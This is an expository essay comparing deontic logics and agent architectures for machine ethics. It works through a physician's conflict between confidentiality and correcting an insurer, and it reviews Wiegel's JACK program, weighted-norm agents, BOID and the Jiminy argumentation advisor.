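Rewriting the conditionals doesn't help much. If the duty to notify becomes O(d → n), it follows from the ban alone. In every ideal world the physician discloses nothing, so "if he discloses, he notifies" is trivially true there, as is "if he discloses, he sells the record". If the rule against false alarms becomes ¬d → O¬n, it follows from the fact that he has disclosed. Either change makes one of the four statements redundant, although each should add information.

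Pigozzi and van der Torre give a consistent version with no redundant statements. It makes both conditionals hold necessarily. But its ideal worlds are odd, because the physician keeps the secret and still sends a notice of a breach.

The same pattern occurs in real law. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes a case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. An agreement with the customer also requires it to keep data it has processed lawfully. The company then processes a man's data unlawfully. When the researchers encoded this in standard deontic logic, a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. It also derived that the company must kill a woman called Mary, that it must erase the data, and that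 it must not erase them.

Specifying when each duty applies and who bears it can resolve some of these puzzles. The physician discloses before he gives notice, so a logic with time can represent that he ought not to have disclosed on Monday and ought to notify on Tuesday. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds cases in which one body breaks its duty and the authority that supervises it acquires a duty as a result. In other cases, a body no longer meets a requirement that it used to meet. This need not be a breach, so the duty to investigate is an ordinary one.

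Time doesn't solve every case, however. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot in which there ought to be no dog, but there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog and no sign if there isn't. An insurer might likewise rule that a sales file must contain no medical data, but must carry a warning label if it does and no label if it doesn't. These duties all apply to the same file at the same time.

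### What the main repairs give up

Several families of logic avoid the contradiction, but they have different drawbacks. The physician's case provides three norms for testing them: the ban on disclosure, the duty to correct a known falsehood, and the duty to notify the patient of a breach.

With defeasible rules, the programmer can rank the ban above the duty to correct. The logic then derives the duty not to disclose and withdraws the conclusion that the physician must correct the insurer. Without a ranking, a typical defeasible logic derives neither duty. Hatschka and colleagues get a similar effect with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. They write each duty as a constraint that a solution may violate at a penalty, and a penalty at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels. In one of their tests, a parent has promised to meet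 a friend for dinner when her child needs emergency help. They put the promise at level 2 and the help at level 3, and in the solver's only solution she must help the child.

They also warn against encoding a duty that arises from a breach as an exception. "You may disclose if you notify the patient" would make disclosure acceptable, but notifying the patient is only the least the physician can do once he has disclosed. In their own encoding, a solution may not contain both a prohibition and the forbidden act, so after the disclosure the prohibition drops out of the solution and only a penalty remains.

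A general drawback of defeasible rules is that their conclusions are provisional. A new fact can cancel a permission to disclose after the physician has sent a letter he can't take back. In 2007 Wiegel also thought that defeasible logic lacked well-developed decision procedures, though he stressed that he was not rejecting it. That objection is weaker now that answer set programming has fast solvers. Hatschka and colleagues used answer set programming to filter the moves of a program playing Pac-Man under ethical rules, an application still far removed from medical practice.

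The philosopher John Horty treats norms as defaults, rules that support a conclusion unless something defeats them, and orders them by priority. A default loses to a higher-priority one that supports the opposite. If neither the ban nor the duty to correct has priority over the other, there are two acceptable outcomes, one in which the physician discloses and one in which he doesn't. On a bold reading, he ought to do anything that at least one acceptable outcome supports, so he has both duties, though not a duty to do both at once. This keeps the conflict visible, but he cannot fulfil both duties. On a cautious reading, he ought to do only what every acceptable outcome supports, so he has neither duty and no instruction on whether to disclose. Settling the conflict requires giving one norm priority over the other and justifying that choice.

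*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies defaults to a version of Chisholm's puzzle and requires every obligation derived from them to be consistent with the facts. Once the physician has disclosed, the obligation not to disclose (O¬d) fails this requirement and is no longer derived, so it stops conflicting with the duty to notify. The drawback is that an agent that checks only its current obligations cannot tell that it has broken one.

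A norm, such as an order to leave the room, is neither true nor false, so input/output logic stores each norm as a condition paired with a requirement. It then collects the requirements whose conditions the facts meet. When these requirements clash with each other or with the facts, a cautious version of the logic considers every subset of the norms that is as large as it can be without a clash, and keeps only what all these subsets require. Before the physician answers, this version keeps neither the ban nor the duty to correct.

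Once he has disclosed, nobody can comply with the ban, so no subset includes it. The duty to notify correctly follows. But the ban was the only norm that conflicted with the duty to correct, so disclosure itself also becomes obligatory. A program that reviewed its conduct this way would conclude that it had been obliged to commit the breach. To prevent this, the programmer must also keep the output of the complete set of norms, in which the broken ban still appears.

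Anyone using input/output logic must also choose whether one obligation can trigger another. In an example from Pigozzi and van der Torre, a man owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must write a receipt if the man pays. Peter should not be obliged to write the receipt before he has the money. They suggest letting an agent assume that it will fulfil its own duties but not that others will fulfil theirs. By the same reasoning, the attending physician has no duty to answer a letter that the insurer ought to have sent but hasn't.

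Preference-based logics rank possible worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. In the physician's case, the best worlds are those where the physician keeps the secret, followed by those where the physician discloses it and notifies the patient, and then those where the physician discloses it without notice. A conditional obligation O(n | d) is true when n holds in the best worlds where d holds. The ban on disclosure therefore remains after the breach, alongside a duty to notify the patient given disclosure. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that Chisholm's puzzle led logicians to conditional obligations of this kind.

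In these logics, a conditional duty does not become an actual one even when its condition holds. Pigozzi and van der Torre show that On does not follow from the fact d and O(n | d). If this step were allowed, along with the step from the ban and the rule against false alarms to O¬n, the contradiction would return. The GDPR experiment illustrates the limitation. In a preference-based logic called system E, the tools found the company's rules consistent and no longer derived a duty to kill Mary. But the researchers' published tests for system E do not check whether the company must now erase the data, which is what a data-protection officer would ask. A preference-based logic also hides the physician's original conflict. If disclosing and keeping silent are equally good, neither is obligatory and both are permissible, so he appears to have a free choice.

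Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic allows conflicts: Od (d is obligatory) and Fd (d is forbidden) can both be true without anything else following. This is possible because O and F apply only to simple statements, never to combinations with "and" or "or". The restriction also blocks an old paradox of standard deontic logic, in which a duty to mail a letter entails a duty to mail it or burn it. Without belief operators, reasoning in the logic is computationally no harder than in propositional logic.

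The restriction rules out some sound reasoning. In one of Horty's examples, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight, so he ought to perform alternative service. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language can't express the duty to do one or the other. Because both of the physician's duties remain in force, the logic alone doesn't determine what he should do. The agent chooses the act with the lowest total weight of broken norms, and someone has to supply those weights.

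## Building the agents and running the insurance case

The formulas of DEAL served only as a specification for the Delft program, which does not run them. Wiegel wrote the program in JACK, which adds ready-made parts for agents to the Java programming language. The program could carry out office procedures step by step, but it lost some of the logic's distinctions.

### From formulas to plans

Most elements of the logic have a counterpart in JACK:

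| In the logic | In the program |
|---|---|
| A person or office | An agent, which holds beliefs and plans |
| Knowledge and belief | A belief set, which is a table of facts |
| A request for information or a change in data | An event |
| Seeing to it that something happens | A plan that sends a message or changes a belief set |
| Obligation, permission and prohibition | A plan together with the tests that decide whether it may run |
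| Sphere | A label on the data, which those tests check |

A belief set works like a small database. Wiegel gives an example that stores the condition of a patient's liver, heart and lungs, and an agent can look up the condition of the lungs by the patient's name and number. JACK removes an old entry when a new one contradicts it. This keeps an agent's facts consistent, but its duties can still conflict even when every fact is right.

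Wiegel considers the difference between knowledge and belief a matter of degree and leaves it out, so the program stores both in the same way. This omission matters in the insurance case. If the attending physician's table lists an illness and the insurer's table does not, the program doesn't record which is correct. A duty to make the insurer *know* something also becomes a duty to send a message, whether or not the message is true.

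A plan must pass two tests before it can run. The relevance test checks whether the plan suits the event, for example whether a physician can handle a request from a patient. The context test checks the agent's beliefs, for example whether Dr. Elby is the physician of the patient Drostel. It contains blanks, called logical variables, which JACK tries to fill from the belief sets. JACK makes a separate copy of the plan for each way of filling them, so a physician's agent with three patients awaiting results gets three copies of the plan to inform a patient. The programmer can have JACK run one copy, run them in turn until one succeeds, or run them all, which is the only setting that fulfils the duty to every patient.

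JACK has no built-in notion of obligation. Wiegel writes that, for an engineer, an obligation is not fundamentally different from any other plan, since feeding a poor person and blowing one's nose are both sequences of actions. A plan counts as an obligation because the programmer ties it firmly to an event and ranks it above other plans. The program therefore can't derive one duty from another, as a logic can. If a plan fails to run, the program doesn't record a broken duty unless the programmer has arranged for it to do so.

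### One change in a patient's health data

Wiegel illustrates the mechanism with a duty to inform a patient whose health is getting worse. It takes five steps:

1. Someone changes an entry in the patient's health data.
2. The belief set automatically posts an event called HealthChange.
3. JACK looks for plans that handle this type of event and finds one called InformMedical.
4. The plan's context test compares a value carried by the event with the number 20.
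5. If the value is above 20, the plan runs and calls a routine that informs the patient.

The text beside the code describes rising blood sugar but then has the plan run when the value is *below* a threshold. The code must be the correct version, because an agent built to match the text would alert patients with low values and ignore those whose blood sugar had risen. The example's belief set also stores health as a yes or a no, so it could not supply a number to compare with 20. The excerpts are better read as illustrations than as parts of one working program.

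The DEAL formula obliges a physician to inform the patient of any fact about the patient, but the code obliges the agent to report only values above 20. Someone chose that threshold while programming. It appears nowhere in the logic, so a medical reviewer who read only the formulas would not see it.

According to Wiegel, only a request for information or a change in data can set off moral reasoning about information. He counts discovering that someone else holds a false belief as a change in data, because the agent has stopped believing that everyone else is right. The physician's agent can therefore acquire a duty to correct the insurer, but only if it compares the applicant's form with the medical record. Without that comparison, no event occurs and no plan starts, a gap that the logic also had.

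Wiegel had wanted one plan to serve both triggers, a request for information and a change in data, but a JACK plan can handle only one type of event, so he needed separate plans that did the same thing. This drew his attention to a moral difference between the triggers. People who request information already know, or at least suspect, that it exists. When data change, the people concerned may not know, so they depend more on someone else fulfilling the duty to inform them.

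### Why information became an agent

In most organisations, a person or department owns a file and decides who may see it. Wiegel gives the information its own agent, which keeps the data intact, answers requests from those with a right to access it, and informs those who are owed the information. He compares this to the genetic code, which contains both information and the means of copying it.

He gives several reasons for the design. All information follows the same template, so the rules apply in the same way everywhere. The information agent is not influenced by other interests, whereas a clerk may want to do a colleague in marketing a favour. It also takes over administrative tasks that people tend to forget, or can't do when the data are on a network they can't access.

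The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the insurer still writes the agent's plans. The design protects clients from employees who ignore the insurer's rules, but an insurer that wants its marketers to see medical data can give them access in the template, and the agent will then grant it every time.

Control over the data also becomes difficult once the agent has answered a request. Wiegel notes that the data should be inseparable from the mechanism that governs their spread. But his experiment includes a plan called UpdateKnowledge, with which a recipient presumably stores its own copy of what it has learned. A human recipient can also repeat the information to others.

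The design also slows the system down, because an agent that could have looked up a fact in its own tables must now send a message to another agent and wait for the reply. Wiegel reports longer processing times and a heavier processor load. He did not consider this a problem at the scale of his experiment but thought it might become one in a larger system. He gives no measurements, so an insurer could not estimate the delay or the added load from his work.

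He also considers the objection that such a guard is too mechanical, since it is sometimes right to withhold information or tell a white lie. He replies that ethicists have not described these subtleties precisely enough to program, and that stricter rules may do more good overall because many well-meant lies go wrong. The first reply is fair, but the second is an empirical claim that he doesn't support with data, and it is least convincing in an emergency.

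### Filters for prohibitions and triggers for duties

In their 2009 paper, Wiegel and van den Berg set their case in a hospital where a software assistant handles patient data. The case involves a poorly insured patient, the patient's general practitioner and the insurer. It is useful for comparing duties to disclose with bans on disclosure, because a program has to handle the two differently.

A duty to do something can start a plan. Suppose the assistant must tell the general practitioner about a new diagnosis. Entering the diagnosis posts an event, which triggers a plan that sends the message. Any plan that gets the message to the practitioner fulfills the duty.

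A prohibition has no such plan. Wiegel considered giving a prohibition its own high-ranking plan but found nothing to put in it. For example, someone drinking coffee is not killing anyone, but drinking coffee is hardly a plan for not killing. He therefore preferred to add a condition to the context test of every plan that might break the prohibition, so that a plan that fails the condition is never a candidate.

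Unlike triggers, filters have to cover every way of performing an action. Wiegel observes that one way of saving a life is enough, but stopping ninety-nine out of a hundred ways of killing someone is not. Suppose the hospital's assistant is forbidden to tell the insurer the patient's diagnosis. If the programmer puts a filter on the plan that answers the insurer's questions but overlooks the plan that sends out bills, the insurer can work out the diagnosis from a bill that names the treatment. For a poorly insured patient, this could affect the cost of future cover.

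A filter can also hide a conflict of obligations. Wiegel mentions as a drawback that a plan removed by a filter never reaches meta-level reasoning. In the insurance case, a filter that requires consent would remove the physician's plan to correct the applicant's false statement. The program would then have no conflict to settle, and confidentiality would outrank correction without anyone having written down that ranking. The insurance experiment avoided this by having a ProtectPrivacy plan compete with an ObligationToInform plan. However, ProtectPrivacy looks much like the kind of plan Wiegel found problematic a year later.

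Some researchers let agents break norms and take a penalty. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) call an agent "regimented" if it has no choice but to comply, and they build one that can choose to break a norm. Their example is a program that proposes plans to a team after an earthquake. Setting up a survivors' camp earns 18 points, and breaking the ban on building a shelter too soon after a shock loses 5. If breaking the ban were the only way to set up the camp, the plan would still gain 13 points, so the program could recommend it. A filter would have removed the plan before anyone saw it. This flexibility suits a program that advises people, but a filter is safer for one that releases medical files on its own.

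### What to do about an act that nobody listed

No programmer will list every act and person in advance. JACK offers two ways to treat a missing entry in a belief set. Under closed-world semantics, the belief set contains only true statements, and the agent treats anything missing as false. Under open-world semantics, the belief set contains both true and false statements, and the agent treats anything missing as unknown.

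Suppose a paramedic treating an unconscious patient asks the hospital's assistant about drug allergies, and nobody has entered a rule for paramedics. The same rule will apply to a stranger who claims some other role that the programmer forgot:

| The assistant treats an unlisted request as | Paramedic | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Gets no warning of an allergy | Gets nothing |
| Allowed | Gets the record at once | Also gets the record |
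| Unknown | Depends on a further rule | Depends on the same rule |

Wiegel prefers open-world semantics for moral rules. He argues that agents do not know everything, and that under closed-world semantics anything the modeller forgot to list as good would count as wrong. That consequence follows only if the table lists what is good or permitted. If it lists prohibitions, closed-world semantics makes every act the modeller forgot permissible under DEAL's definition, so the stranger would be allowed to get the record.

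Whether the closed-world choice is restrictive therefore depends on what the table lists. Confusion on this point may explain why the body and conclusion of the 2009 paper disagree about which of the two choices is restrictive. A programmer who followed the wrong passage could build an assistant that does the opposite of what the hospital wanted.

Shams and colleagues explicitly choose the permissive default, which lets their agent do anything no norm prohibits. They also assume that the agent knows every available action. This makes the default much less risky because the designers can review them all, but a hospital that receives requests from outside has no complete list of actions to review.

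Even if the agent treats the paramedic's request as unknown, a context test must come out true or false. If the plan for releasing data requires a known permission, the test fails and the paramedic gets no data. If it requires only that there is no known prohibition, the test passes and the stranger gets the record too. For "unknown" to make a difference, the programmer has to write another plan, such as one that asks a doctor on duty. For medical records, it is probably best to refuse unlisted requests in general, with an emergency plan that releases allergies and current medication and alerts a person who can check afterwards.

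### What the insurance experiment found

The program has two basic types of agent. Informational agents guard data, and "moral agents" represent people. Wiegel extended the moral agents into roles such as physician and applicant. A screenshot of the project lists seven types of event and ten types of plan, including plans to request information, grant or deny a request, and protect privacy. The program reads its settings from a configuration file, so the researchers could enlarge the experiment without rebuilding its basic parts.

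The main result is that the implementation ran. Wiegel concludes that executable code can capture all the moral concepts relevant to exchanges of information, including people, rights, obligations, acts and the information itself. Defining the agents, plans and events took a lot of work, but the individual pieces were surprisingly simple. Most context tests contained only one to four logical variables, and the plans did little more than send events, read data and update an agent's knowledge.

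After adding several agents, the researchers found the number of possible relationships between the pieces daunting and had trouble keeping an overview, even with software to help them. Wiegel believes they would soon have been lost without the software. Adding further agents became fairly easy once the basic mechanisms were in place. Still, the researchers struggled to oversee even a small model of the complex organisations that the project was supposed to help people deal with.

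The researchers responded with two ideas for tracking information. A "moral Chinese wall" separates groups of agents that should not share a piece of information, so if the information turns up on the wrong side, the rules are not working as intended. A "deontic isograph" is a set of agents with the same knowledge of a piece of data and the same rights to it, much as a contour line joins points of the same height. A sample diagram highlights the employees who know the personal data of a client, Mrs. Jones. These tools could help a data-protection officer see at a glance how far a fact had spread. But Wiegel adds in a footnote that the diagram is a conceptual prototype that the researchers had not yet integrated into the experiment, so it is not evidence that tracking caught a leak.

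Wiegel's account of the results leaves out most of what readers need to judge them. He does not give the number of agents or runs, or say what the agents did in any of the five problem cases he had listed. He also reports no measured comparison with paper rules, human staff or a theorem prover. The experiment shows that such a program can be built, but not that it makes information safer.

### The empty plan

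In Wiegel's simplest version, an agent cannot ignore an obligation. He acknowledges that removing the ability to cheat also removes some of the most interesting moral questions. He then adds meta-level reasoning so that an agent can choose between conflicting plans, and claims that with this addition "the full moral reasoning spectrum can be supported".

Wiegel's example is again a change in a patient's data. Several plans fit the event, including one that informs people with an interest in the data and one that protects privacy. JACK passes the choice to a meta-level plan, but Wiegel says in a footnote that this plan is empty in the example. Two simpler mechanisms settled the conflict: the order in which the plans appear in the agent, which he calls prominence, and a rank that the programmer gives them, which he calls precedence. He compares these to the quick reactions people use to catch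 a ball.

The order of an agent's plans can produce the wrong result even when the programmer has chosen it carefully. Wiegel describes JACK as running the first plan and, if that fails, trying the next. Suppose the first plan is to protect privacy and the second is to inform the insurer. If the privacy plan fails because of a technical fault, the agent may then send the insurer the data. A safe program would have to stop when the privacy plan fails.

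The claim about the full spectrum is true in a weak sense. A meta-level plan in JACK can contain any reasoning that someone can program, but the same is true of any program in Java itself. The experiment doesn't include an agent that weighs two duties in light of the facts. Its agents are still implicit under a definition that Dennis and Slavkovik report, because they do not use their autonomy to make moral judgements.

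### Whether the logic helped

Wiegel concludes that combined modal logics are of little use for implementing moral behaviour, and his own program is consistent with this. No part of JACK applies the axioms of DEAL, and the programmers had to construct obligations themselves. Wiegel agrees with Joseph Halpern, who doubts that robots need to reason in formal logic, since people rarely do when deciding how to act. Halpern thinks logic is more useful to designers for reasoning about the system.

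However, the experiment does not fully support this verdict, because Wiegel did not build a version that used a theorem prover to compare with his hand-written program. Some of the program's weaknesses, such as the threshold that appears only in the code, arise because the program departs from the logic. Proving that the code obeys the formulas would be a separate task, which he did not attempt.

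### How an agent recognises what it is doing

Logic and JACK cannot determine which rule applies to an act. Wiegel uses one belief set for general rules, such as "lying is forbidden", and another for particular acts, such as saying "I'm a millionaire". To connect them, the agent has to recognise that this sentence, from this speaker, is a lie. It also has to recognise which acts matter morally, but no formula in the program specifies that an act like scratching one's ear normally does not.

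Wiegel considered training a neural network to do this but expected very modest results from the technology of 2007. His short-term solution was what programmers call strong typing. The designer labels each act in advance with the person it affects, its consequences and how that person evaluates them, and the agent reasons only with these labels. He thought this would work in a restricted field such as a hospital, much as speech recognition first worked in law and medicine, where words have fewer possible meanings.

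In the insurance case, a programmer has already done the hardest part, which is deciding what counts as disclosing medical data. Sending a medical form counts because the programmer labelled it that way. The help desk's answer to the bank, "waiting for blood tests", is probably labelled "progress report", so a filter on medical data would let it through.

Wiegel also proposed filtering plans by their outcomes, using a list of forbidden results that the program loads when it starts. The programmer would no longer have to list every act that leads to such a result. But the agent would have to predict each plan's results, and Wiegel concedes that without this ability it could not exclude any plan in advance.

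## Choosing which obligation gives way

In the Delft program, the plan that should have chosen between conflicting duties was empty. Other researchers have proposed ways to fill it, which differ mainly in what people must supply beforehand. The physician's case is a good test of these proposals. While answering the insurer's question about the applicant's heart, he sees that the applicant has denied having another illness, which the applicant's consent does not cover. On the strict reading of the duty of truth, the physician's duty to correct the false answer conflicts with his duty of confidentiality. He can tell the insurer, or keep silent and ask the applicant to correct the form.

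### Ranking the duties in advance

The Delft agents needed only a rank for each plan. If the plan to protect privacy ranks above the plan to inform, the physician's agent always withholds the information. A data-protection officer could check such a ranking in minutes and know what the agent will do.

When the method fails, this rigidity is also usually the cause. The agent gives the same answer whether the applicant has left out a sprained ankle or a fatal disease. The programmer can let the ranking depend on circumstances, but someone then has to decide which duty takes priority in every combination of them.

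### Ordering beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

In 2001 Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani, Leendert van der Torre and two colleagues proposed an architecture called BOID, after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Unlike Bratman's model, it makes obligations a separate component. Each component holds rules of the form "if this, then that", and the designer ranks the components. The program starts from the observed facts and applies a rule from the highest-ranked component with an applicable rule, provided the result doesn't contradict its earlier conclusions. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new.

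An agent's type depends on how it ranks four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. A realistic agent puts beliefs first, so its desires cannot change what it takes to be true. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse. A simple-minded agent ranks intentions above both, so it sticks to what it has already decided to do. The four components can be ordered in 24 ways, six of which put beliefs first.

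Suppose the hospital earns fees from the insurer, and the physician's agent has a desire to keep the insurer happy. A social agent keeps the applicant's secret, while a selfish one discloses it. A simple-minded agent that has already committed to replying today sends the letter before the applicant has had time to correct the form.

Ordering the components does not help with the physician's original problem, because confidentiality and correction are both obligations. Unless the designer also ranks the rules inside the obligation component, BOID produces two acceptable outcomes, one for each duty. The ordering is more useful for preventing an employer's commercial wishes from having the same priority as duties.

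### Putting a cost on each broken norm

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes an agent that can temporarily suspend a norm, incurring a penalty. The designer writes each norm as a formula about time, such as "at every future moment, the robot is undamaged", and gives it a weight. The agent also needs a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

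At every time step, the agent either keeps or suspends each norm. Suspending a norm with weight w at step t adds a penalty of γ<sup>t</sup>w, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that keeps the total penalty for an endless breach finite. The program searches for the course of action with the lowest expected total penalty.

They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with γ = 0.99. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting a person be injured 40,000. When a puddle that would damage the robot took three steps to evaporate, the robot waited, because the penalty for waiting was 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97, less than the 200 for damaging itself. When there was broken glass and no way to warn anyone, the robot vacuumed it up and took the penalty of 200, because ignoring the glass for even one step would have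 carried a penalty of at least 5,001.

In the last test, the robot could warn a person who was probably on the phone. It did so and then left the glass there for good. The total penalty was 103.96, including 100 for never cleaning the room again. By the same arithmetic, raising the weight of cleaning from 1 to 2 would bring the total to 203.96, and the robot would do better to damage itself by vacuuming up the glass, because breaching a trivial duty for long enough can outweigh breaching a serious one.

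The same thing can happen to the physician. The weights here are invented for illustration. Telling the insurer costs 60, once. Each day on which the insurer still has the false belief costs 10. If the physician keeps silent, the applicant corrects the form on any given day with probability p. With γ = 0.99 per day, the expected cost of silence is

10 × [1 + 0.99(1 − p) + 0.99²(1 − p)² + …] = 10 ÷ [1 − 0.99(1 − p)].

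Replacing the 10 with an unknown weight and setting the cost equal to 60 gives the weight at which the answer changes, 60 × [1 − 0.99(1 − p)].

| Daily chance that the applicant corrects the form | Cost of silence | Cost of telling | Cheaper act | Weight of correction at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 60 | Keep silent | 12.5 |
| 5% | 168 | 60 | Tell the insurer | 3.6 |
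| 0% | 1,000 | 60 | Tell the insurer | 0.6 |

With the weights unchanged, the agent switches from protecting a patient to exposing them when the daily chance that they will own up falls below about 16%. A physician could only guess at that chance.

The wording of the norm matters even more. A disclosure breaks "The physician never tells the insurer" once, for a penalty of 60. It breaks "The insurer never knows" every day afterward, for a total penalty of 60 ÷ 0.01 = 6,000. At a 20% chance of correction, this raises the flip point from about 12.5 to about 1,250. A hospital lawyer could approve either wording without noticing that the second protects the patient a hundred times more strongly.

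Discounting causes another problem, because an agent may simply postpone a wrong. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a breach of confidence a year from now counts for less than 3% of the same breach today. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that the validity of discounting moral wrongs is debatable. Their method also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Ten norms can be kept or suspended in 1,024 combinations at each step.

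Engesser and Ciabattoni's 2026 logic needs a designer to supply weights too. In Shams and colleagues' agent, the value of a goal can also outweigh a broken norm, as in their earthquake example. Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent avoids this by minimising the penalty for broken norms before it considers any other goal. This is an important safeguard for an insurer's agent, because otherwise a valuable enough contract could outweigh a breach of confidence.

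### Separating the good from the right

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that Wiegel and van den Berg only suggested how meta-level reasoning about ethics might work. Cointe et al.'s own model has two stages. The agent first labels acts using a theory of the good, which contains moral values and rules such as "lying is bad". It then approves or rejects each act under each ethical principle in a theory of the right, considering what it can do, what it wants to do and how the act was labelled. A ranking of the principles determines which act the agent chooses.

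Their worked example comes from Benjamin Constant's objection to Immanuel Kant's strict ban on lying. A man is hiding in a house, and a killer asks the owner where he is and threatens her. She can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. She ranks three principles, with the most important first:

1. Satisfy the doctrine of double effect. The act must not be bad in itself, its bad effect must be neither intended nor the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.
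2. Avoid any act that a moral rule forbids.
3. Do what is possible and has at least one moral rule or desire in its favour.

Refusing to answer satisfies all three, so the model selects it. Oddly, the paper's table also lists telling the truth as satisfying double effect, although it leads the killer to his victim. Without the ban on forbidden acts, the model would rate the two options equally right.

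The same principles can be applied to the physician. "Vouch for the form" means assuring the insurer that everything in it is correct:

| Act | Double effect | Breaks no moral rule | Has something in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the insurer | No | No | Yes |
| Vouch for the form | No | No | Yes |
| Keep silent and ask the applicant to correct it | Yes | No | Yes |

Telling the insurer the truth violates the doctrine of double effect because the breach of confidence is the means by which the insurer learns it. Vouching for the form is a lie. Silence breaks the duty to correct the insurer's false belief, but that belief is only a side effect, so silence is the preferred option.

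However, silence passes only if the physician has a proportionately grave reason for leaving the insurer in error. Someone must already have judged confidentiality important enough, and that judgement answers the original question. The weighing is still done, but in one cell of the table, where it is easy to overlook. Cointe and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has no degrees of desire or rightness, so it can't distinguish a minor omission from a major fraud unless the rules treat them differently.

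An agent using the model can also judge other agents. In a test program about Robin Hood, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin doesn't believe that Peter is poor, so he judges the gift unethical. Little John does believe that Peter is poor, and when the researchers substitute his beliefs for Robin's, the verdict changes. A hospital could use this method to review a physician's conduct according to what he knew at the time, and so avoid blaming him for failing to correct a falsehood he couldn't have recognised.

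Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, also separate the good from the right, but they derive more of the labels. Two further models, which contain no ethics, simulate what happens after an act and trace which events it caused. An event that negates a person's right counts as bad with respect to that right, and any other event that involves people counts as good with respect to it.

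The framework weights events by the number of people affected, so an event that affects five people counts five times as much as one that affects one. This is a problem in insurance, because an insurer can spread the cost of a concealed illness over thousands of policyholders. The head count then favours reporting the applicant, even if each policyholder would lose only pennies, and the framework's other parameters would have to offset this.

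### Letting the stakeholders argue

Each method so far relies on one set of norms, but the applicant, the insurer and the hospital might not agree on one. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) therefore let each stakeholder supply its own norms in advance. Their program turns these norms into arguments and records which arguments defeat which. It accepts an argument if no other argument defeats it, or if the program has rejected all those that do. A set of arguments that the program can accept together is called an extension. If obligations in different extensions conflict, the stakeholders face a moral dilemma.

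Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments, taken together, already resolve the conflict. If not, it combines their norms, so that one stakeholder's definition can trigger another's rule. As a last resort, it applies its own rules about which stakeholder to prefer in that situation. Liao and colleagues reject both majority voting and a permanent ranking of stakeholders, such as always putting the law above the user.

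Their running example, a smart speaker that overhears a threat, illustrates pooling. The manufacturer wants the device to collect data without permission in such a case. One of the manufacturer's norms also counts being registered in Norway as legally doing business there, and the law requires any company that does so to comply with the GDPR. Only together do the two parties' norms give the manufacturer this duty, which conflicts with the data collection it wants.

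For the physician, three invented arguments are enough:

- A, from the applicant: the illness is outside the consent, so keep silent.
- B, from the insurer: a physician who writes to us answers for the whole form, so correct the falsehood.
- C, from pooled norms: the hospital counts the signed form as limited consent, and the law makes a physician with limited consent answerable only for the points it names. He therefore does not answer for the whole form.

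A and B defeat each other, so without C there are two extensions. C defeats B. If B does not defeat C, Jiminy accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A, and the physician keeps silent. If B also defeats C, the dilemma remains, and Jiminy needs a rule such as "on medical data, prefer the law to the insurer". The paper's definitions allow one-way defeats, so the modeller's choice of direction can decide the case, as a weight would.

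Stakeholders can also supply exceptions. The paper mentions one that lifts confidentiality when clients are a threat to themselves or others. If the applicant were a bus driver hiding his epilepsy, this exception might allow the physician to disclose it, though it would better justify telling the licensing authority than a life insurer.

Jiminy depends on stakeholders foreseeing the kinds of situation that will arise, and a group that nobody invited cannot contribute norms of its own. In this case, the other policyholders have an interest in honest forms, but the insurer's norms represent them only where their interests match the insurer's.

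Jiminy's arguments also start from facts that the agent already has. The physician's record could be the document that is wrong, for example if it contains another patient's diagnosis. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) deals with such conflicts through an "adjudicator" agent, which receives incompatible reports from other agents, works out what to believe and how strongly, and recommends a solution to people, with reasoning that a machine can check. But people must first choose the ethical theory it applies, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the applicant and the insurer about which duties the physician has.

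### Who sets the priorities

Each of the methods gives the physician an answer only after people have supplied some form of priority:

| Method | What people supply | What it can offer as an explanation | What happens in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rank | An order of plans | The rank | The order in the program decides |
| BOID | An order of components and of the rules inside them | The rule that blocked the other | Several outcomes remain |
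| Weighted norms | Weights, probabilities and a discount factor | The norms it suspended and their cost | Any of the cheapest acts will do |
| Ranked principles | Moral rules, principles and an order of principles | The principle that favoured the act | Lower principles decide, or several acts remain |
| Jiminy | Each stakeholder's norms, and rules on whom to prefer | The arguments it accepted and rejected | Several recommendations may remain |

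Jiminy's explanation will be the most useful to an applicant who complains, because it shows which argument defeated the insurer's and who supplied it. "Silence cost 48 and disclosure 60" is more precise but less useful to him, since he would have to ask where the numbers came from. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave for future work a way for the agent to justify its behaviour.

*Dialogues on moral theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) suggests a procedure for choosing the priorities themselves. It defines a moral theory as a set of rules and an order among them. Agents propose theories, each with a utility for every agent, and a criterion selects one.

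Suppose the choice is between ranking confidentiality first and ranking correction first. These utilities are again invented:

| Theory | Patients | Physicians | Insurers | Total | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality first | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Correction first | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 1 |

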